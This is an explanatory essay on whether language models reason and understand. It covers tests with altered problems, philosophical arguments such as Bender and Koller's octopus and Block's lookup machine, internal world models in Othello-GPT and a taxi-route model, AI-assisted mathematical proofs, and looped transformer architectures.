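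Accuracy on such a test may drop because the new numbers have more digits, which makes the arithmetic harder without changing the reasoning. A small drop can also be due to chance. A model that answers 90 of 100 questions correctly could easily score 85 on another 100 of the same difficulty. In Kurtulush's tests, the changes clearly lowered one model's score but made little difference to the other two.

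Another way to alter a problem is to add an irrelevant detail. A problem about how many apples someone picked might mention that five were small, and a careless solver might subtract those five. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested 38 models on graduate economics problems with and without an irrelevant detail. When the models did not have to explain their answers, their accuracy was 55 per cent without the detail and 44 per cent with it.

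Random variation in sampling seems unlikely to explain this difference. The study also measured how often the final answer changed over five rounds, and the answers were about equally stable in both conditions, at 0.86 and 0.87 on a scale where 1 means no change. If the red herring had only added randomness, the answers should have changed more often. It seems instead to have led the models consistently to a different, wrong answer. A plausible reason is that most exam questions in the training data mention only details that the solver needs.

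Even the wording of a simple statement can affect whether a model answers correctly. In the discussion of LeCun's argument, a commenter described a chessboard to an early version of ChatGPT and asked where the white rook was. When the description listed the coordinates of three empty squares before the rook, the model was right in one of ten tries. Without those coordinates, and with "three" written as a word, it was right in six of ten. The commenter guessed that the model linked the coordinates of the empty squares with the rook because text about chess usually gives coordinates for pieces. The sample is small and the commenter changed two things at once, but it would be easy to repeat the test and change them separately.

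### The smallest problem a model gets wrong

In *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, Sato (2026) looks for the easiest problem that a model fails. The "zero-error horizon" is the largest size n for which a model solves every problem up to that size. For strings of 0s and 1s, a horizon of 4 means that the model gets all 30 strings of up to four digits right and at least one of the 32 five-digit strings wrong.

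In most of the tests, the prompt told GPT-5.2 to give only the answer.

| Task | Horizon | A problem just beyond it | GPT-5.2's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply two numbers | 126 | 127 × 82 = 10,414 | 10,314 |
| Is the number of 1s odd or even? | 4 digits | 11000 (even) | Odd |
| Are the brackets balanced? | 10 brackets | A string of 11 (not balanced) | Balanced |
| Fewest colours so that linked points differ | 4 points | A network of 5 points (2 colours) | 3 colours |

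The multiplication result is better than it may look, since the model correctly computed all 15,876 products of numbers up to 126. The bracket result is more surprising because an odd number of brackets can never balance.

Tokenisation is a stronger candidate than serial depth for explaining these errors. If the tokeniser splits "11000" into two tokens, the model receives no separate vector for each digit and must have learned which digits each token contains. Writing the string as "1 1 0 0 0" would show how much this matters. Serial depth is not a convincing explanation because combining five digits in pairs, for example, takes only three rounds. Sampling is not the cause either, because the tests used the most probable token each time.

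In January 2026, Sato also tried a string of brackets in ChatGPT with reasoning on, and the model still often gave the wrong answer. A reasoning model has enough steps to count a few brackets one by one, so the fixed number of layers cannot explain this failure, although the model may not have used the extra steps to count.

The horizon depends on a single error, so it is useful for finding weak spots but unstable as a measure of ability. The 32- and 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models both scored 98.6 per cent on products of numbers up to 99, but their horizons were 33 and 42. The 14-billion-parameter model's horizon ranged from 26 to 43 depending on the wording of the multiplication in the prompt.

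Sato also used the Qwen2.5 models to study whether larger models rely less on memory. In the smallest model, correct answers were more common for products that appeared often in a large collection of web text, with a correlation of 0.27. In the largest, the correlation was only 0.04. The share of wrong answers that were off by a multiple of ten up to 100 rose from 58 per cent in the smallest model to 90 per cent in the largest. People make the same kind of error when they forget to carry a digit, so Sato concludes that the larger models have moved from memory towards a method.

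Other explanations could account for part of these two results. When a model is nearly always right, its accuracy varies little, so the correlation with word counts would shrink anyway. A model can also get the last digit right using the shortcut that Dziri and colleagues found, and any error it then makes will be a multiple of ten. Still, the two results together make pure memorisation unlikely in the larger models.

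### Right once and right every time

The most recent evidence comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), for which Google researchers wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, some in text and some with pictures. One shows several coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in groups of four, each with an original and three close variants.

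*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports results for 18 models on questions grouped into families of variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of questions correctly on a single try, and with four tries at each question they solved every family at least once. When a family counted as solved only if the model answered every variant correctly on all four tries, the same five models averaged 85.8 per cent, and the highest score was 92.4 per cent, by GPT-6.2 Astra. Across all 18 models, the gap between the share of families solved at least once and the share solved every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

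Four variants with four tries each make 16 answers. If a model were right 97 per cent of the time and its errors were independent, it would get all 16 right only 0.97¹⁶ = 61 per cent of the time. The best models did much better than this, so their errors must cluster in certain families. Sampling still matters within those families, because the models could find the right answer on at least one try.

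Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of wrong answers. Giving models more time to reason helped much less with these questions than with text and symbols. This is consistent with a perception problem, since a longer chain of thought cannot recover a detail the model missed in the picture. Researchers could check whether the model misreads the picture or miscounts by giving it an exact written description of the mugs and the steam. If it then counted correctly every time, the error would lie in reading the picture.

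Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries, and they also looked for failures that people would find absurd. The scores therefore exaggerate how often models fail on easy questions in general. But they do show that a model can solve a problem and still get it wrong on another try or after a detail changes.

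## Does success on reasoning tasks show understanding?

A model that solves a problem and then fails a close variant has probably learned less than its first answer suggested. Critics often go further and say that it does not understand what it writes. Whether this follows depends on what "understand" means, and people in the debate use the word in at least four ways:

| Meaning | A possible test |
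|---|---|
| Grounding: connecting words with the things they refer to | Pick the coconut out of a pile of fruit |
| Having an internal model: representing how some part of the world works | Keep track of a board game from a list of moves |
| Generalising: dealing with cases unlike those already seen | Solve a problem that nobody has solved |
| Applying: using a concept one can explain | Define an ABAB rhyme scheme, then write a verse in it |

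A system can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, a chess program keeps perfect track of the board, but most could not recognise a chess set in a photograph.

Just before ChatGPT came out, Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, surveyed the arguments over whether language models understand language, and the physical and social situations it describes, in any humanlike way. According to *Understanding Understanding* (2024), they concluded that researchers need to define "different modes of understanding", and that a machine's might differ from a person's. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) says they described understanding as causal knowledge about concepts, which are internal models of outside things and of oneself. By that standard, a system that gives good answers does not understand unless something inside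 it represents the world well.

### The octopus and the telegraph

Bender and Koller (2020) argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding) that a system trained only on the form of language, the text itself, has no way to learn meaning. They define meaning as the relation between a piece of language and what the speaker intends to communicate.

Their best-known illustration involves two people on separate islands who talk by telegraph through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but after listening long enough it can predict what each person will say. It then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of them. It handles small talk well. Then the person on the other island, who has only a few sticks, asks for help against an attacking bear. The octopus has never connected "stick" or "bear" with anything, so it cannot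 work out useful advice.

The argument has three premises:

1. Meaning connects language with something outside language.
2. Training on text alone gives a system nothing but text.
3. Text alone cannot establish the connection.

The third premise is the most doubtful. People write about the world, so patterns in their writing reflect it. If a text describes ropes that pull, tie and snap but never pour, that rules out many things "rope" might refer to. The web also contains far more about bears and sticks than two islanders would telegraph to each other, and a current chatbot can give sensible advice about both.

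Bender and Koller could reply that a system can give good advice about bears without any link between the word and the animal. This reply preserves the argument about meaning, but it also implies that no typed conversation could show whether a system has that link, so success on a reasoning task would not be evidence for or against the link.

The second premise no longer describes the leading models, which also learn from pictures and, through reinforcement learning, from the results of their own actions. Bender and Koller's conclusion covers only systems trained to predict text. Pictures may still not provide enough grounding. When Kelly and colleagues gave models questions that most people find easy, most of the wrong answers came from misreading images, which suggests that any grounding the models have is still unreliable.

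### A machine that looks up its replies

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued against the idea that the ability to converse sensibly is enough for intelligence. He imagined a machine built to pass an hour-long test by typed conversation. Only a finite number of such conversations are possible, so in principle a team of programmers could list every one in which one side's replies all make sense. To keep the replies consistent, they might write what one particular person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha, would say.

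When a person types a sentence, the machine picks at random one of the recorded conversations that begin with it and prints the next sentence. It does the same after each later message, using only conversations that match the whole exchange so far. Its replies are always sensible, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply in advance.

Block compares it with a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Once we know the method, the man's good moves are no evidence of his own ability. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

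The obvious objection to Block's machine is that it would be too large to build. Block considers an estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences. At 100 sentences an hour, there would be 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible hour-long conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He answers that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence. *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence*, a 2015 Harvard blog post, defends such tests by arguing that no memorising machine could pass one.

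A language model with 91 billion parameters of 16 bits each stores about 1.5 trillion bits, which is less than one bit for every 600 of Block's sentences, even before they are combined into conversations. A model that replies sensibly to whatever people type must therefore compute most of its replies from something much more compact than a list of conversations. It might still rely on shortcuts. Block suggests that a small store of conversations plus a "bag of tricks" could do as well as most people, and Kambhampati's claim that models retrieve approximate plans is a similar but milder suspicion.

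Block accepts that a machine could be intelligent. He writes that if people built one with general mechanisms for learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own. His argument is a reason to examine a model's internal workings before drawing conclusions from its answers.

### Defining a concept but failing to use it

Exams let teachers infer a person's general ability from a few answers. Someone who can define a haiku can usually recognise one, so a teacher does not have to test them on every poem. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that this inference can fail for language models.

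They define an interpretation of a concept as a function f that labels every relevant piece of text as valid (1) or invalid (0). The correct interpretation is f*. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks that haikus have lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, for example, will make the same mistake in every haiku. A "keystone" is a minimal set of questions S that rules out all the human misunderstandings:

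if f is a human interpretation and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

A model has potemkin understanding of a concept if it answers every question in the test set S correctly but its interpretation of the concept, f, still differs from the correct one, f*. The name comes from Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them.

To look for such cases, Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as analogy, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. The definitions were correct 94.2 per cent of the time. The models then had to classify examples, write new ones that met certain conditions, and edit examples so that they did or did not fit the concept. The table shows how often the models failed these tasks for concepts they had defined correctly.

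| Model | Classifying | Writing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| All seven models | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the classification error rates so that guessing would score 1. A score of 0.55 therefore means that about 28 per cent of the answers were wrong.

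In one case, GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, then completed a verse with a word that did not rhyme. When asked whether the word rhymed, it correctly answered that it did not. A broader test had models produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then classify it as one or the other in a separate query. On average, the classification contradicted the original answer about 11 per cent of the time. This was rare for OpenAI's o3-mini but happened in almost a third of cases for GPT-4o.

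These results are good evidence that the models of 2024 and early 2025 often could not apply a concept they could define. The evidence that people don't fail this way is much weaker, because nobody gave people the same tests. Mancoridis and colleagues only present examples of errors that they think a person who understood the concept would not make. Many students can recite a definition and then misapply it. Some of the correct answers were also matters of judgement, such as whether a Reddit post shows a particular psychological bias.

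Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They added classification questions to the keystone, so that a model had to use the concept as well as define it, and found only a modest improvement on later questions. However, they then counted a concept as understood only if the model answered ten more questions correctly. A model that is right 95 per cent of the time would get all ten right only 60 per cent of the time.

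A shortage of computation does not explain the failures well. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model based on DeepSeek-V3, was somewhat better than V3 at classifying, about the same at writing and clearly worse at editing. If the models had mainly lacked sequential steps, R1's chain of thought should have helped with all three tasks.

### A board inside the network

Block's advice to look inside is easiest to follow with a small network and a simple world, such as the game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board, and each move flips any lines of the opponent's discs that it traps. One move can change many squares, so the list of moves does not directly show what is on the board.

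*Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes Othello-GPT, a small GPT model that learned to continue lists of Othello moves. It never received the rules or a picture of the board, yet the moves it predicted were nearly always legal. The researchers found that they could use probes to read the contents of each square from the model's internal vectors, which suggests that it had learned more than superficial patterns such as which moves tend to follow which.

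*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) offers an analogy. Suppose you are playing Othello, and an eavesdropper can hear the moves but can't see the board. The eavesdropper starts calling out legal moves, and you find that they have arranged two kinds of seeds in a grid that matches your game. The natural conclusion is that the eavesdropper has been tracking the board and using that record to choose moves.

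A probe can find information that has no effect on what a model writes, as the work on rhymes in Llama showed, so the board representation found in Othello-GPT might not have influenced its predictions. To test this, the Othello-GPT researchers changed the model's internal vectors to represent a different position, and its predictions changed to fit the altered board. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) treats this as confirmation that the representation helps cause the model's moves.

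Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, then found a simpler description of how the model represents the board. The model labels each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. The rules for a legal move depend on this distinction. Using this description, the researchers could change the board inside the model by adding and subtracting vectors. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game and found that all of them learned the layout of the board.

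Othello-GPT is also evidence against a strong reading of the octopus argument, because the network received only the names of moves and still recovered the structure of the board. It did not learn that the discs are round or that people play the game on a table. Text can therefore teach a model how the parts of a domain relate to one another without connecting those parts to anything the model has perceived.

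### The taxi model's map of Manhattan

Keyon Vafa, who also worked on the potemkin study, had earlier found a seemingly opposite result. For *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan to predict the next turn from the start, the destination and the turns so far. The most accurate model made legal turns 99 per cent of the time. But when the researchers reconstructed a street map from its routes, the map looked little like Manhattan and contained many streets that do not exist.

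Vafa and colleagues also tested whether the models treated the same place consistently. If two routes reach the same intersection and have the same destination, any continuation possible after one should be possible after the other. The models often failed this test, and they also performed badly when forced to take detours. The researchers concluded that the models were very far from recovering the true map.

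Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the most accurate model and reached a different conclusion. At one layer, they could identify 99.6 per cent of the intersections with at least 90 per cent accuracy. When they edited the vector that represented the taxi's location to place it next to its destination, the model usually chose the turn that would reach the destination from there. A separate internal signal worked like a compass. When they fixed it to north or south, the taxi went that way. When they removed it, the taxi still made legal turns but had great trouble reaching distant destinations.

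They attribute the illegal turns to the model sometimes mistaking its location on a largely correct map. The model represents 4,516 intersections with vectors of 1,600 numbers, so the representations overlap. When the signal for the true location is weak, a different intersection can become more active, and the model may make a turn that is legal only there. Intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar representations, which makes many of these mix-ups harmless.

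The signal was weakest late in long trips. In the test used to reconstruct the map, the median trip started 32 moves from the destination, compared with nine in training. The model made an illegal turn on 8.5 per cent of these trips and on 25.6 per cent of those with forced detours. Strengthening the correct signal or removing the interference prevented many of the illegal turns.

Beckmann and colleagues also checked 146 pairs of routes from the consistency test. In every pair, including the 94 that failed the test, the model had represented the correct intersection at the end of both routes. The failures came from the difficulty of the whole journey, not from an error about where the two routes met.

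The model's internal map is good but not perfect. When Beckmann and colleagues activated the model's representation of an intersection and specified a turn, the correct next intersection responded most strongly for 76.6 per cent of the streets they tested. Vafa and colleagues were right that the model was unreliable, which is what matters to a passenger, but they were wrong to infer from its bad routes that its map was bad. Good routes would not have proved that the map was accurate either.

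*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that adding layers substantially improved results on the taxi routes, while longer vectors hardly helped. This fits the theory, because following a route means updating a location after every turn, much like composing permutations. A model with too few layers could therefore learn the streets and still lose track of the taxi's location.

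### Comparisons with people

People also make inconsistent mistakes. Block points out that anyone in a long typed conversation will misread sentences, get confused or stop paying attention, and that his perfect machine would do far better than a person. People also need paper for long calculations. Someone who cannot work out 4,738 × 2,961 in their head may still understand multiplication, and we normally let people write when we test whether they do.

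This is a good reply to anyone who treats a single error, or the need for a chain of thought, as proof that a model understands nothing, but it doesn't show that models do understand. Mancoridis and colleagues accept that people make mistakes, but argue that human mistakes follow patterns that exams can detect. The reply is also weaker when a model fails questions that almost everyone finds easy.

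The comparison with working on paper is also inexact, because writing helps people and models for partly different reasons. A person working mentally can keep going for several minutes but usually has trouble remembering intermediate results. A model that answers directly has the whole question available throughout but only one pass through its layers.

### The mathematics of 2026

Until recently, sceptics could point out that most reasoning tests have known answers. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis concerns how closely the prime numbers follow their expected distribution (Yates, 2026, *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*). The proof is about 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean.

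Volunteers checked the proof within a day. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that it is correct. They used two tools to confirm that the theorem in Alpöge's code was the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independent programs to check the proof.

Two weeks later, OpenAI published an AI-generated disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which said that a four-dimensional space with the topology of a sphere must also have the sphere's smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the Lean proof covers one counterexample, while the six accompanying papers describe infinitely many.

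These results are most directly relevant to generalisation. A programmer has already thought of every clever reply that Block's machine gives, but nobody had thought of these proofs, so the models cannot have memorised them whole. The models could still have built on existing ideas, as mathematicians do. Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, notes that OpenAI gave two arguments, one of which follows a programme that Morrison helped to develop. The Lean proof covers the other argument.

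Some ability to choose promising steps must have guided the search, because Lean only checks the steps it receives. If each of 50 steps had 1,000 plausible options, there would be 10¹⁵⁰ sequences, far too many to find a proof just by producing attempts and having Lean reject the bad ones. However, Alpöge's part in the work makes it hard to say how much of the Riemann proof was Claude's own.

The proofs provide weaker evidence about internal models. It would be surprising if a model could produce them without representing the mathematical objects involved, but the taxi study shows that inferring a representation from outputs alone is risky. The proofs provide almost no evidence about grounding, since a proof about the zeros of a function does not depend on connecting any word with a physical thing.

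Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that no readable version of the proof exists. Alpöge said that a written version ran to about 60,000 pages, after first giving a figure of over 250,000 as a joke. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, comments that we now know the hypothesis is true without knowing why.

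This is nearly the reverse of potemkin understanding, in which a model explains a concept but cannot use it. The missing explanation of the Riemann proof does not show that Claude cannot explain mathematics. Anthropic describes an earlier result about the same function that Claude wrote up as a paper, which two mathematicians then examined. The lack of an explanation mainly limits what people understand about the Riemann proof.

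### Does fixed computation rule out understanding?

The new proofs also show very little about what a model can do in one pass. Anthropic reports that, in a related project, Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days to produce a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Each line needs at least one token, so writing them took at least 13 million forward passes. A model with limited computation per pass can still do a great deal of reasoning over that many passes.

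A critic who infers a lack of understanding from fixed computation per token needs another premise, such as that a system understands only what it can work out without writing anything down. Few people would apply that standard to a mathematician. More computation does not guarantee understanding either. Block imagines a computer that imitates a person by calculating the path of every particle in their body, and he doubts that it would be intelligent despite the vast amount of computation.

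The limit on computation per token has no bearing on grounding. Bender and Koller's premises do not mention computation, and more of it would not give the octopus in their thought experiment any experience of coconuts. The limit also has little to do with whether a model can apply a concept that it can explain. Judging whether two words rhyme takes few steps, and the extra steps available to DeepSeek-R1 did not reliably help.

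The fixed computation per token limits how well a network can update its internal model of the world. Othello-GPT and the taxi model both held useful representations within a fixed number of layers, but a long enough sequence of changes can exceed what those layers can track. This does not necessarily mean the network lacks understanding, since a person can also lose their place in a city they know well.

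The limit matters most for generalisation. If TC0 and NC1 differ, a model that has learned exactly how to combine two permutations must still fail to combine long enough lists of them in a single pass. The same knowledge is enough for a list of any length if the model can write down each intermediate result.

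## Can a model be given more computation per token by repeating its layers?

A looped transformer runs some of its layers several times for each token. This approach, which researchers also call recurrent depth, lets the model do more sequential computation in a single pass without adding new layers. Writing out intermediate results, by contrast, spreads the computation over several passes.

Repeating layers suits problems that require the same operation in every round. To compose permutations with the balanced tree, a standard transformer has to learn the same rule separately in each group of layers, while a looped transformer can learn it once and reuse it, as in Merrill and Sabharwal's construction.

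### How a looped transformer works

Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, divide most looped language models into two families. In the simpler one, the whole stack of layers repeats. In the other, only the middle layers repeat, and the computation goes as follows:

1. The entry layers run once and turn the token vectors into a first interpretation of the text.
2. The model sets up a working state, which can start as a copy of that interpretation or as random numbers.
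3. A small extra layer merges the working state with the output of the entry layers.
4. The repeated block, a stack of ordinary layers, turns the merged vectors into a new working state.
5. The model goes back to step 3 until it has finished its last loop.
6. The exit layers run once and turn the final state into probabilities for the next token.

Every position in the text has its own working state, and attention moves information between positions in every loop.

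Step 3 re-injects the input so that the working state doesn't have to carry everything the model still needs from the prompt through every loop. Huang and colleagues trained models with and without this step. Re-injection raised scores by four to seven percentage points on two programming tests and on a set of varied reasoning tasks with worked examples, but lowered them by about three points on two mathematics tests. Starting from random numbers brought no consistent benefit.

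### The cost of three loops

A hypothetical model has 24 layers: 6 entry layers, a repeated block of 12 and 6 exit layers. If the repeated block runs three times, each token goes through 6 + 12 × 3 + 6 = 48 layer applications. If the vectors have 2,048 numbers, each layer has about 50 million parameters. The table compares this model with two standard ones, leaving out the parameters that convert tokens to vectors and back.

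| | 24 layers, run once | 24 layers, middle 12 run three times | 48 different layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.2 billion | 1.2 billion | 2.4 billion |
| Layer applications in sequence | 24 | 48 | 48 |
| Arithmetic operations per token | 2.4 billion | 4.8 billion | 4.8 billion |
| Memory for the parameters | 2.4 GB | 2.4 GB | 4.8 GB |
| Memory for a text of 10,000 tokens | 2.0 GB | 3.9 GB | 3.9 GB |

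The operation counts use the rule of thumb that a pass takes two operations each time it uses a parameter, including repeats. The last row covers the key-value cache, which holds the vectors that attention reads from earlier positions. The repeated block receives different inputs in each loop, so the model has to store a new set of these vectors each time.

Looping therefore reduces the memory needed for parameters, but not the computation or the size of the cache. Training also takes more resources, because the learning signal must pass back through every loop.

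Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language model design, gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model from July 2026 that runs its 22 layers twice. Its developers tried sharing one cache between the two passes. This halved the cache but made the model worse, so they released the version with separate caches. They also found that using more than two passes improved the model only slightly and made training slower and less stable.

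### From the Universal Transformer to learned halting

Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues introduced the idea in 2018 with the Universal Transformer, which applies a single layer repeatedly. They also explored adaptive halting, which lets the number of repetitions differ between positions in the text. After each repetition, a small trained function gives every position a halting probability. The model adds these up and stops updating a position once its total passes a threshold. If the probabilities are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.35 and the threshold is 0.99, the position stops after the third repetition. The number of repetitions is also capped.

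The Ouro models, which researchers at ByteDance and several universities released in 2025, use a similar exit gate. As Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, explain, the gate estimates a probability λ of stopping after each loop. The probability of having stopped by loop n is:

1 − (1 − λ₁) × (1 − λ₂) × … × (1 − λₙ)

Suppose λ is 0.2 after the first loop, 0.5 after the second and 0.6 after the third. The total after each loop is then 0.2, 0.6 and 0.84, so with a threshold of 0.8, the model uses the result of the third loop. An operator can lower the threshold to save computation or raise it to allow more loops.

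Such a gate is hard to train. Later loops usually predict the next token a little better, so training shifts the gate towards them. They then receive more of the learning signal and improve further, until the gate always selects the last one. To prevent this, Zhu and colleagues rewarded the gate for spreading its selections across loops. In a second stage, they froze the rest of the model and trained the gate to continue only while the latest loop had reduced the prediction error by more than a small amount.

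In practice, the gate may not save any computation. According to Raschka, the released Ouro software runs all the loops and then selects which result to use. The fast software that generates text for reinforcement learning is also designed for every token to take the same path, which hindered Zhu and colleagues when they tried such training.

Mixture-of-Recursions, a method from 2025, uses a small router to set how many times each token passes through the shared layers. In one version, the router assigns each token one, two or three passes at the start, based on the token's vector. Raschka notes that a standard transformer did better at the smallest size tested, but the larger looped models matched the standard ones and often outperformed them.

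Adaptive halting addresses LeCun's complaint that easy and hard questions get the same computation, at least up to the maximum number of loops, whereas a fixed number of loops only increases the computation for every token equally. Any fixed maximum also leaves the model in TC0, because its depth does not grow with the length of the text.

### Looped language models in 2025

Jonas Geiping and colleagues showed that repeating layers could work in a general language model. Their model, Huginn, has 3.5 billion parameters and was trained on 800 billion tokens. It has two entry layers, a repeated block of four layers and two exit layers. At 32 loops, each token goes through 132 layer applications (2 + 4 × 32 + 2), although the model stores only eight layers.

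Huginn's developers picked the number of loops at random during training so that the same model could run with 8, 32 or 64. According to Raschka, accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, levelled off after about eight loops. Accuracy on school mathematics and programming kept improving with more loops. Huginn can also stop early without a trained gate, by comparing its next-token probabilities after successive loops and stopping when they barely change.

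In the same year, Nikunj Saunshi and colleagues found that a model that runs a few layers many times could match a much deeper standard model on reasoning tasks. They also proved that a model with T loops can reproduce T steps of a chain of thought. As with the theorems about written steps, training may not find weights that do this.

Zhu and colleagues tested looping with far more training data in two models called Ouro. The smaller model has 1.4 billion parameters in 24 layers, and the larger has 2.6 billion in 48. Both run the whole stack four times, for totals of 96 and 192 layer applications per token, and were trained on 7.7 trillion tokens. The researchers began with eight loops but cut the number to four after sudden jumps in the training error. The table compares the two models with standard models from Alibaba, before any training as reasoning models.

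| Benchmark | Ouro 1.4B | Qwen3 4B | Ouro 2.6B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 67.4 | 73.2 | 74.6 | 76.6 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 48.6 | 51.4 | 55.7 | 53.7 |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 78.9 | 72.9 | 81.6 | 83.1 |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 82.4 | 59.6 | 90.9 | 62.3 |

Each Ouro model does about as well as a standard model with roughly three times as many parameters, and much better on competition mathematics. However, the larger Ouro runs its layers four times, so it uses about 10 billion parameters per token, counting repeats, which is more than Qwen3 8B uses. The comparison therefore shows a saving in memory but not in computation per token. Qwen3 was also trained on almost five times as many tokens, while Ouro's later training concentrated on mathematics, code and worked solutions, which may explain part of its lead on MATH500.

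Zhu and colleagues also trained versions to write a chain of thought. The larger one scored 64.7 per cent on the 2024 AIME competition, compared with 73.0 for Qwen3 8B, but scored slightly higher than Qwen3 8B on a set of olympiad problems. A looped model can therefore combine extra loops with written reasoning, and it still writes when a problem requires more steps than its loops provide.

### How much is a repeated layer worth?

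To measure what looping adds, researchers have to separate it from differences in data and size. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, trained 116 small models that all had 20 layer applications per token. The standard models had 20 different layers. The others had four layers that ran once and a block of eight, four or two layers that ran two, four or eight times. They fitted the results to this formula:

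error = E + A × (N_once + r^φ × N_rec)^(−α) + B × D^(−β)

Here N_once is the number of parameters in layers that run once, N_rec is the number in the repeated block, r is the number of loops and D is the number of training tokens. The fit determines the other values. The important one is φ, which would be 1 if running a block four times were as good as having four different blocks, and 0 if the repeats added nothing.

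Schwethelm and colleagues found that φ is about 0.46. A block that runs four times has the capacity of about 4^0.46 = 1.9 different blocks but takes as much computation as four. In the 20-layer design, the model with four loops stores eight layers and has the capacity of about 4 + 4 × 1.9 = 11.6 layers, but takes as much computation to run as 20. By their estimate, a looped model with 410 million parameters performs like a standard one with 580 million but takes as much computation to train as one with a billion.

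φ depends on the design. It rose to 0.65 when the model carried two parallel streams of information between loops and could scale and mix them. It fell to 0.38 when training sent the learning signal back through only the later loops, a common way to save computation. The error still went down, because the saved computation was used to train on more data, but each loop contributed less.

The looped models in that comparison had fewer parameters than the standard ones, so the result may not rule out looping for developers who have enough memory. *SMELT*, a study from September 2026 that Raschka summarises, removed this disadvantage. It used mixture-of-experts models, in which developers can add parameters without adding much computation per token. The researchers ran the middle half of the layers twice, shortened the vectors to offset the extra computation, and added experts until the total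 parameter count matched. They estimated that the looped models needed 7 to 18 per cent less training computation to reach the same error. Looping seems to be worthwhile if the developer can restore the lost parameters without adding much computation.

Average prediction error also hides differences between tasks. Huang and colleagues trained four models on the same 336 billion tokens. Three store 28 layers, and the fourth has 112 different layers and four times as many parameters. In the last three columns of the table, each token goes through 112 layer applications. The scores are percentages and come from models without re-injection.

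| Benchmark | 28 layers, run once | Whole stack run 4 times | Middle 12 layers run 8 times | 112 different layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 29.1 | 55.0 | 62.0 | 64.2 |
| MATH500 | 12.8 | 20.8 | 32.8 | 47.6 |
| MMLU | 39.9 | 46.3 | 47.3 | 54.9 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 25.2 | 28.5 | 28.6 | 38.8 |

Repeating the middle layers gave 94 per cent of the improvement from adding 84 layers on school word problems, but only 25 per cent on general knowledge. It also worked better than repeating all the layers, especially for mathematics, perhaps because the first and last layers can then specialise in reading the input and producing the output.

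Schwethelm and colleagues found no consistent difference on mathematics or simple reasoning tasks. Their models were much smaller and may have been too weak at such tasks to reveal one. Huang and colleagues used more than ten times as much training computation per model.

### Facts and two-hop questions

Repeating layers reuses the same parameters, so it adds no capacity for storing facts. Zhu and colleagues estimated that looped and standard models both store about two bits of knowledge per parameter. They found that looped models did much better on tasks that require combining facts, including multi-hop questions.

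A standard model may identify the linking name in a two-hop question only after the layers that store the second fact have run. A looped model runs those layers again, so the name can enter them on the next loop. Biran and colleagues did something similar by hand when they moved a vector back to an earlier layer.

Repeating layers can help a model combine two facts only if the repeated block includes the layers that store the second fact. Training must also make those layers work with a name that the model has inferred rather than one that appears in the prompt.

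### When more loops make a model worse

Accuracy often peaks near the number of loops used in training and then falls, even though more loops should help if each one refines the answer. In *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran Ouro 1.4B with different numbers of loops on five mathematics tests. They also fine-tuned it, once with ordinary training on mathematics and once with a method designed to make the loops stable.

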